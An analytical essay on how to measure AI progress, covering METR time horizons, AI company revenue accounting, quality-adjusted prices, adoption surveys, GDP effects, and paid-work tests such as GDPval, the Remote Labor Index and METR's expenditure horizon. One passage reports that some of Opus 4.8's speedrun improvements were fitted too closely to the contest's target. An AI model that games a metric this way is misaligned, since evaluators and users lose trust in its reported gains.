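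Lewis also considers what would follow if minutes were units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The difference is 426 minutes, so this single version update would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

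The margins of error on both horizons are wide, but better measurements would not remove the problem. Measured in hours, each doubling of the horizon adds as much as everything before it. Someone who buys labour by the hour might accept this, since a model that can take over jobs twice as long may be worth twice as much, but that is a claim about the value of the work and needs separate evidence. Lewis's argument doesn't establish that the logarithmic scale is right either. Equal steps on that scale are roughly equal changes in the log-odds of completing METR's tasks, which need not be equal steps in capability.

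### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a mechanism that would make hours more meaningful. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he considered a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon would mean halving the rate of fatal errors. The ratio of two agents' horizons would then be a ratio between their error rates, which is a real property of the agents and not just a result of how METR labels its axis.

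The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. For the agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the predicted horizons are 39 minutes and less than 2 minutes. METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Ord's formula applied equally to every task, six runs on the same task should all have had the same result for only 3% to 7% of these tasks. So whether GPT-5 succeeded depended much more on the task than on luck during the run.

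If failure rates can differ between tasks, the overall success curve cannot show whether the rate is constant within each task. Suppose that success falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer. Agents may become more reliable as they work, or each task may have a constant failure rate that is low for some tasks and high for others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that time-horizon curves cannot distinguish such explanations, but that repeated runs on the same tasks can help under further assumptions, which METR's data do not verify.

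*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay to results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. A forecaster can use either curve, but a good fit is weak evidence that agents fail in the way the curve implies.

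### Whose time, and in which field

A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR mostly timed people who were new to the code they worked on. In a small experiment with issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a horizon of two hours in contractors' time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. The AI agents performed about as well as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than it would expect from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

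METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were very different and sometimes grew at different rates. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark's time estimates, which are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. They may underestimate how long contractors need, especially on easy problems.

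The method hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in tasks that involve understanding videos, and that Matthias Mertens and colleagues later found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that some simple spatial tasks take people very little time but are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long. If success does not reliably fall as tasks get longer, the length at which it reaches 50% is a poor measure of what a model can do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that something other than human time may be a better measure of difficulty for robots.

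### Horizons on real work

In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how their models perform in the companies' own work. Naam's comparison at an 80% success rate produced gaps of 33 and 41 times. Naam also used Epoch's index to infer a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

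One objection Naam responds to is that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. This has some force, because METR's older tasks could not confirm a horizon of 26.7 hours at any success rate. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which use the best model from any company, but it cannot explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, for which Naam matched the models.

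The third objection is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. Suppose that a model can't complete 15% of a company's tasks, whatever their length, perhaps because the request is faulty, and that the other tasks follow METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its odds of success on those must be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which shortens its 80% horizon by 75%, while its 50% horizon shrinks by only 30%.

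Differences in whose time is measured could explain more of the gap. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time their own staff need, METR's experiment suggests that contractors would take 5 to 18 times as long on the same tasks. That would leave a gap of roughly two to eight times, which messier work and a few impossible tasks could plausibly explain. Both sets of horizons could then be accurate, even though an hour would represent different amounts of work on the two scales.

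A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, METR's trend will overstate how quickly AI is getting better at real research work. METR's first paper gives some reason for doubt, since models improved at a similar rate on its messier and cleaner tasks, though even the messier ones were test tasks that a program could score. Four months of data from one company are also limited evidence. OpenAI's staff may have given harder jobs to better models, which would hold the internal horizon down even while the models improved.

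## Revenue, prices and adoption

A dollar is the same unit in METR's tasks and inside OpenAI, while an hour of human work may represent different amounts of work in the two places. Money also has a true zero, and revenue can't saturate as MMLU did because no test designer limits how much AI can earn. A payment shows what somebody was willing to give up to use AI.

Gregory Lewis doubts that any existing measure puts capability on a meaningful scale, but he thinks economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary. They avoid the argument over what "capability" means. The price a customer will pay for a better model measures how much the improvement is worth to that customer, not how much more capable the model is. Everyone can also see why a doubling of unemployment would matter, while few people could say whether they should care about a score of 300 on Epoch's index. Most accounts of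 how AI could transform the world also involve drastic changes to the economy. Lewis adds that the modest record of economics keeps people from expecting too much of its numbers.

### What the laboratories earn

AI companies usually publicise a run rate, also called annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 count puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at \$100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives \$105 billion by August, up from \$30 billion at the start of the year. The combined figure had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

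Since then the two companies' revenues have diverged. Anthropic's run rate reached about \$81 billion on October 31, roughly 14% more than a month before, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an \$81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was about \$50 billion at the end of November. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected.

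To calculate its run rate, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. One busy month therefore counts as if it would last all year. The company's recorded revenue gives lower figures:

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Run rate on October 31, 2026 | \$81 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | \$68 billion |
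| First nine months of 2026, as recorded | \$33 billion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the last figure. All three can be correct, because a company growing this fast has earned much less over the year than twelve times its latest month's revenue. But anyone comparing companies needs to know which figure each one uses. Companies can extrapolate a run rate from as little as one day's revenue, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own.

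The two companies also count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays \$100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full \$100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, about 20 cents on the dollar according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was \$70 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue \$20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure followed Anthropic's method, and that it was \$50 billion under OpenAI's own.

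The way a company counts sales made through partners can greatly change its reported revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces. Suppose a company sells \$50 billion of AI services directly and another \$50 billion through partners, and keeps 20% of the partner sales. Its revenue is \$100 billion if it counts the partner sales in full and \$60 billion if it counts only the share it keeps, and both methods comply with accounting standards.

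Adding up revenue across the industry also overstates demand, because AI companies sell to each other. Suppose a customer pays \$100 to an app maker, which pays \$60 to an AI lab for the use of its model, and the lab pays \$30 to a company that hosts the model. The three companies together report \$190 of revenue from \$100 of demand. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* uses these totals to explain how the research firm Exponential View avoids the error. Exponential View counts only what each company adds, which here is \$40, \$30 and \$30. The AI Daily Brief reports that this method gave \$110 billion of AI revenue over 12 months.

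Removing duplicates doesn't correct for investors who are also suppliers. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that Anthropic spends part of their investment on their cloud services, which obscures how much it would buy from them without that money.

### Revenue and value

Even a perfect count of revenue would measure what AI companies receive, which can move in the opposite direction from what their customers get. Revenue is price times quantity. Suppose that a service translates a million pages a year at \$1 a page. The price then falls tenfold, to 10 cents, and customers have five million pages translated:

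$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} = \frac{1}{10} \times 5 = \frac{1}{2}$$

Over the year, revenue falls from \$1 million to \$500,000, while output grows fivefold. Customers save 90 cents on each of the original million pages, or \$900,000. Each of the four million additional pages is worth at least 10 cents but less than \$1 to them. If those values are spread evenly over that range, customers gain an average of 45 cents a page, or \$1.8 million. Users' surplus, which is the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay, therefore rises by \$2.7 million.

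AI demand has recently responded to prices more strongly than in this example. Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* found that each 10% fall in the price of tokens raises use by 12% to 18%. Spending then rises by about 1% to 6%, since $0.9 \times 1.12 \approx 1.01$ and $0.9 \times 1.18 \approx 1.06$. If the same relation held through a tenfold fall in price, use would grow 12- to 37-fold and revenue 1.2- to 3.7-fold. That is a long extrapolation from small price changes, but it suggests that falling prices have not held back total revenue so far, though they do make revenue grow far more slowly than use.

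Free use adds nothing directly to revenue. In *AI's Overlooked \$97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average was \$98. Across an estimated 82 million users, this comes to about \$97 billion for 2024, when the main AI companies earned about \$7 billion from American users. The \$97 billion is probably an overestimate, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But even a fifth of it would be well above revenue.

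Competition can also hold down a company's revenue while its technology improves. OpenAI's pretraining loss reached a new low in November 2026, but its revenue run rate hadn't changed for two months. Forlini's article attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and also describes growing pressure from Google and Anthropic. You and Bye combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue to remove the effect of one overtaking the other, but this doesn't correct for customers who move to Google or to open-weight models.

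Subsidies can push revenue up. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of \$13.5 billion in the latest quarter. At a run rate of \$50 billion a year, revenue for a quarter would be \$12.5 billion, which is less than that loss. Much of the loss presumably pays for research and future models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its services below cost. But if investors cover part of the cost of serving customers, some current users might be unwilling to pay the full price.

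A payment also shows only that the AI was worth something to the buyer. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found violating its usage policies. A fraudster's subscription adds as much to revenue as a hospital's, even though the fraudster's victims would pay to keep the fraudster from using the AI.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

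Economists who want to separate price from quantity need to know what a customer gets for a dollar. A price per token isn't enough, because a token from a 2026 model may be far more useful than one from a 2023 model. A quality-adjusted price instead tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. If $q$ is a benchmark score, then

$$P_q(t) = \text{the lowest price at date } t \text{ among models that score at least } q$$

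Nordhaus's price of computing power follows the same idea, with a standard bundle of computations in place of the score.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI calculated the price of reaching several levels of performance on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and levels, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell from \$20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The fall was only about threefold a year when they looked at open models,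 to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the contribution of cheaper hardware. Because of these adjustments, the difference between the threefold and 40-fold figures does not show that price declines have slowed.

Some of the variation between tasks in how fast prices fall is real. A company can train a small model to match an older, larger one on short factual questions, while long programming tasks may still need a large model. The measured rate also depends on when the price series starts. Customers pay a premium when a frontier model first reaches a score, and the price falls steeply once a few rivals catch up, so a series that starts on the day the score is first reached will show a faster fall than one that starts a year later.

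The unit of price can also change the result. Suppose a new model costs a fifth as much per token as an old one but uses ten times as many tokens per answer because it reasons at greater length. The price per answer has doubled, even though the price per token has fallen.

Quality-adjusted prices also share the faults of the benchmark used to hold quality constant. If developers have optimised a cheap model for GPQA Diamond, it may match GPT-4's score there while doing worse at most other work. The calculated price then falls, although a customer who needs GPT-4's full range of abilities still can't buy them at that price.

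This weakens the claim that measuring progress in money avoids the problems of testing. To estimate growth in real output, a statistician divides the growth in revenue by the change in price. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fourfold in 2025. If the price of a fixed quality fell fivefold, their real output grew 20-fold. A 40-fold fall would imply 160-fold growth, and a 900-fold fall would imply 3,600-fold growth. The result depends almost entirely on which benchmark and which score the statistician chose.

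Official price indices reduce this problem by weighting each product by how much people spend on it. A 900-fold fall in the price of a service that few people buy would then count for little. But the weights for AI would have to change every few months, as customers leave old models for new ones that do things the old ones couldn't. A fall in the price of GPT-4's abilities doesn't measure the value of those new uses.

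### Users, tokens and firms

Adoption statistics measure how widely people use AI and leave out price. Official surveys have the advantage of a representative sample and a published question, but the answers still depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share that answered yes rose from about 10% to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording. The business survey run by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, covers only firms with at least ten employees and asks about a list of technologies that includes older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition. Eurostat also asks individuals about generative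 AI. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports a survey of American workers, whose employers may not know which AI tools they use.

| Survey (2025) | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | US firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | about 17% |
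| Eurostat, firms | EU firms with ten or more employees that used any listed AI technology | 20% |
| Eurostat, individuals | EU residents aged 16 to 74 who used generative AI in the past three months | 33% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | US workers aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI for their job | 37% |

These figures are a year old and the current ones are probably higher, but they still count different things. A share of firms gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. In Eurostat's data, 55% of large firms used AI and only 17% of small ones did. If a town has 90 shops of five employees each and ten companies of 500, and only the ten companies adopt AI, then 10% of the town's firms use it, but those firms employ 92% of its workers.

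These surveys provide little information about how intensively people use AI. A worker who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a month counts as much as one who gives most of a job to an agent. Adoption shares also can't rise further once every firm uses AI, however much the models improve.

Counting tokens solves both problems, since heavy users process more of them and the total has no limit. *The State of the AI Economy* puts the global volume at over 30 quadrillion tokens a month. That is more than 3.5 million per person, far more than people could read, so much of the text must pass between programs or consist of documents and code that models reread. It also reports that agents use 1,200 times as much compute as chat. If a company replaces a chatbot with an agent, its token count may grow enormously while its results improve only modestly. A model that solves the same problem in half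 as many tokens would lower the count.

### Lags in both directions

Adoption takes time, so revenue and use can keep growing even when models don't improve. Suppose a model would be useful to 100,000 firms, each of which would pay \$10,000 a year for it. If 10% of them have adopted it after one year, 30% after two, 60% after three and 80% after four, its annual revenue grows from \$100 million to \$800 million without any technical progress. Revenue triples in the second year, doubles in the third and grows by only a third in the fourth, but someone who saw only the first two years could easily mistake this growth for rapid improvement in the model.

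You and Bye think that the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly keep growing for a while if AI progress stopped tomorrow. They distinguish growth that comes from progress from growth that comes from diffusion, the spread of existing technology to new users, and consider both important in the past four years. Revenue forecasts depend on whether each new level of capability opens its own market or all of them fill the same one. If each opens its own, revenue should keep rising as long as models improve, but if they share one market, growth should slow even if models improve as fast as before.

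Revenue can also lag behind capability. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, and the company's revenue rose to an annualised \$1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Part of that increase came from a better product, since OpenAI had been selling closely related models to developers for months before it released one with a simple chat interface. You and Bye suggest that something similar happened with coding agents, which reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in one quarter. Lewis notes that the time horizon curve stayed on trend while programmers changed how they worked. Perhaps earlier models were already good enough, and users and software needed time to catch up.

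A forecaster therefore can't infer technical progress from a revenue curve without knowing how far adoption has gone. Revenue also can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. If it kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and use it to argue that either growth slows within that time or AI reshapes the whole economy.

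### Productivity and GDP

In principle, gross domestic product (GDP) captures gains that revenue misses, such as when a factory makes more goods with the same staff. Productivity statistics divide output by hours worked. But both depend on the same slow process of adoption, and the gains are small at first. You and Bye put the generative AI market at around a thousandth of the world economy. If each dollar spent on AI added three dollars of measured output, AI would have added only about 0.3% to world output over several years, and statisticians often revise a single year's growth by that much.

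GDP also counts only final output. When a law firm buys \$1 million of AI services, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by \$1 million (less its own purchases from others), and the law firm's falls by the same amount unless it earns more or cuts other costs. The purchase adds to total output only when the law firm produces more, or when the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Someone who replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot may lower measured GDP while being better off.

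Spending on AI appears in GDP much sooner than AI's benefits do. GDP counts the construction of data centres as investment straight away, whether or not they later prove useful. Imported chips partly offset this, because GDP includes only what a country produces itself. Rapid growth during a construction boom is therefore poor evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

Earlier technologies took decades to have a large economic effect. The economist Paul David described this delay for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In American factories, electric motors provided less than 5% of mechanical power at the end of the 1890s, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and their share didn't pass half until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came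 when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Software spreads faster than motors, so AI may not need as long, but companies still have to reorganise how people work.

That reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes the effect. Suppose a bank assigns 100 employees to spend two years redesigning its procedures around AI. The national accounts include their hours but mostly don't count the new procedures as an asset, so the bank seems to have become less productive. Later, the unrecorded asset helps the bank produce more, and its productivity seems to rise by more than it really has. Low measured productivity early on could therefore mean either that a technology doesn't work or that firms are investing heavily in one that does.

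When productivity rises, economists still have to find out why. The usual method subtracts the contributions of labour and capital from output growth and calls the remainder total factor productivity. That remainder includes the effects of AI, but also of better management, regulatory changes, shifts between industries and data errors. American labour productivity fell in 2022 and grew by more than 2% in 2024, a swing much larger than any plausible effect of AI in those years. Comparing firms that use AI with other firms doesn't easily solve the problem, because well-run companies tend to adopt new technology first and might have grown faster anyway.

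## The value of the work AI can do

National statistics show a technology's effect only after firms have adopted it and reorganised around it. Testers can get an answer sooner by giving a model a job that people do for pay and asking professionals whether the result is good enough. They can then state the score in dollars without waiting for anyone to buy the product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for building OpenAI's test of economically valuable work.

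### Two tests of paid work

GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, about five per sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task's value is the time it takes multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, and the average value is \$391.

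Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's, without labels, and chose the better one or called a tie. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 did best and won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version in which an AI judge compares models with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs it, gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932 in June. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on version 2 of the test. These Elo ratings include no human professionals, so they don't show whether either model matches one.

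The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from finished freelance work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Its 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork, include animations, floor plans, product designs and audio editing. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost \$633. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they accept the AI's work.

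| Date | Best model tested | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure is from Anthropic's own comparison, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The comparison gives GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Part of the rise in the table comes from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

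Weighting projects by price changes the results. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only \$1,720 of a possible \$143,991, or 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less (\$858 against \$1,180). With so few successes, one expensive project can reverse a ranking.

### Why the two scores differ

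In February 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks but about 4% of RLI projects. Brand and Burnham attribute much of the gap to differences in the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its outputs are usually text or office files. RLI projects had to be ones that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so many involve multimedia work, at which models are much weaker.

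RLI projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but this is probably not the main reason, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI doesn't fall as human completion time rises. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval's instructions are more detailed than a freelancer's brief. The extra detail may contribute, though Brand and Burnham found that both tests give the model all the information it needs.

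GDPval's graders are noisy, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The RLI's evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but two people who each approved a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything.

Replacing the RLI's human evaluators with an AI judge made scoring cheaper but much less accurate. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, which again shows that a test can get the order of models right but the gaps between their scores badly wrong.

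A tester who mixed equal numbers of tasks from both tests would have reported a score of about 39% in February. National wage data could in principle supply better weights, as household spending does for a price index. But wages are recorded by occupation, and a single occupation contains both kinds of task. Both tests also leave out work that requires talking to a client or colleague, so even a perfectly weighted score would cover only part of paid work.

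### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing people and agents at equal cost. Its expenditure horizon applies to problems in which someone tries to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. Let $h(x)$ be the improvement people achieve with a budget of $x$ dollars and $a(x)$ the improvement an agent achieves with the same money, including the cost of experiments. The expenditure horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which the two are equal:

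$$a(x^*) = h(x^*)$$

The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. The method assumes that the agent improves quickly at first but runs out of ideas sooner than people do.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two contestants estimated that six of their improvements took about 140 hours and gave a combined gain of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge's estimates for recent improvements, corrected for its tendency to guess too low, gave about 16 hours per 1%. At \$150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs \$2,400, which METR rounded to \$2,500. The human curve is therefore a straight line that rises by one percentage point for every \$2,500.

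To draw the agents' curves, METR let six models spend up to about \$10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting, so their horizons are \$0. GPT-5.5's horizon is \$2,300 and Opus 4.8's is \$3,300. At its horizon, Opus 4.8 had improved the program by $3{,}300/2{,}500 \approx 1.3\%$. It gained little from further spending, whereas \$10,000 of human labour should buy an improvement of about 4%. The contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain, because some of its changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target.

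The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | \$160 |
| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | \$2,300 |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | \$9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of it. METR considers its estimate of human effort very uncertain, partly because the estimate leaves out the research papers that inspired some contestants. METR argues that a common measure is still useful for comparing models, which seems fair for large differences but not for the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

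METR also points out that the measure will become undefined once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross. Similarly, a chess engine that never loses to a person has no meaningful human rating. METR would then report the price of each 1% improvement from an agent, which is useful but can't be plotted on the same chart as the earlier horizons.

### How much AI speeds people up

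The expenditure horizon covers agents that work alone, but many people use AI as an assistant. Researchers can measure the value of that help by randomly choosing which workers get AI, or which tasks they can use it for. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial in which programmers wrote a small web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, took 56% less time. But everyone did the same self-contained task, and most programmers spend their days changing existing code.

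In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 developers on 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The study randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

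METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

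This kind of selection can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps 25 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving is 17%. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them.

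Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions, and participants in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR's staff put their own speed-up at around twofold, and Anthropic's staff put theirs at around fourfold with the model Mythos Preview. Both organisations advised caution in their reports. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

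Counting output isn't enough to measure the value of AI's work either. Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as fast. The estimate depends on those assumptions. For example, if research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of 1/3, eight times as much code doubles research output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. With a power of 1/6, research output rises by only 41%.

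People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent builds a tool that would have taken someone five hours to build but is worth only one hour of their time, they have gained about one hour, not five. METR's Amy Deng has therefore used transcripts of coding sessions to look for an upper bound on productivity gains, rather than to estimate the gains themselves.

### Adding up the value of tasks

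Estimating the value of a model's work by multiplying its score by a wage bill assumes that every completed task adds its full price, whatever happens to the other tasks. The occupations in GDPval earn \$3 trillion a year, so by this estimate a model that matches professionals on half the tasks would do \$1.5 trillion of work.

Patwardhan and colleagues' own figures show that it doesn't. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. If the model costs $M$, the review costs $R$, the expert's own work costs $H$ and the expert accepts a share $w$ of the results, the expected cost is

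$$C = M + R + (1-w)H$$

For GPT-5, $M$ was about \$0.76, $R$ was \$86 and $H$ was \$361. The model alone was 474 times as cheap as the expert. With an acceptance rate of 39%, its measured win rate, the cost was \$307 and the work only 1.18 times as cheap. Other acceptance rates give these costs:

| Share of results accepted | Cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | \$403 | −12% |
| 24% | \$361 | 0% |
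| 39% | \$307 | 15% |
| 74% | \$181 | 50% |
| 100%, with review | \$87 | 76% |
| 100%, without review | \$0.76 | 99.8% |

A model that succeeds less than 24% of the time is worth nothing in this arrangement, unless the expert can tell in advance which tasks it will do well. The last two rows of the table have the same benchmark score, 100%, but the cost falls more than a hundredfold once nobody needs to check the work. The calculation also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers catastrophic, for example for giving a wrong diagnosis.

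Whole jobs have the same problem. If AI does 90% of a job and a person can do the remaining 10% separately, each worker can produce ten times as much. Going from 90% to 95% doubles output, as does going from zero to 50%. But if the person has to study everything the AI did before finishing the job, most of that gain disappears. If nobody finishes it, the client may pay nothing. An eight-second advertisement, for example, is not worth 13% of the fee for a one-minute advertisement. The RLI's evaluators found that 36% of AI deliverables were incomplete.

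Epoch AI's staff tested models on 11 of their own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met about 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Work that met 65% of the criteria would have been useless to an employer who wanted to replace a member of staff, but it might have been very useful to one who wanted a first draft.

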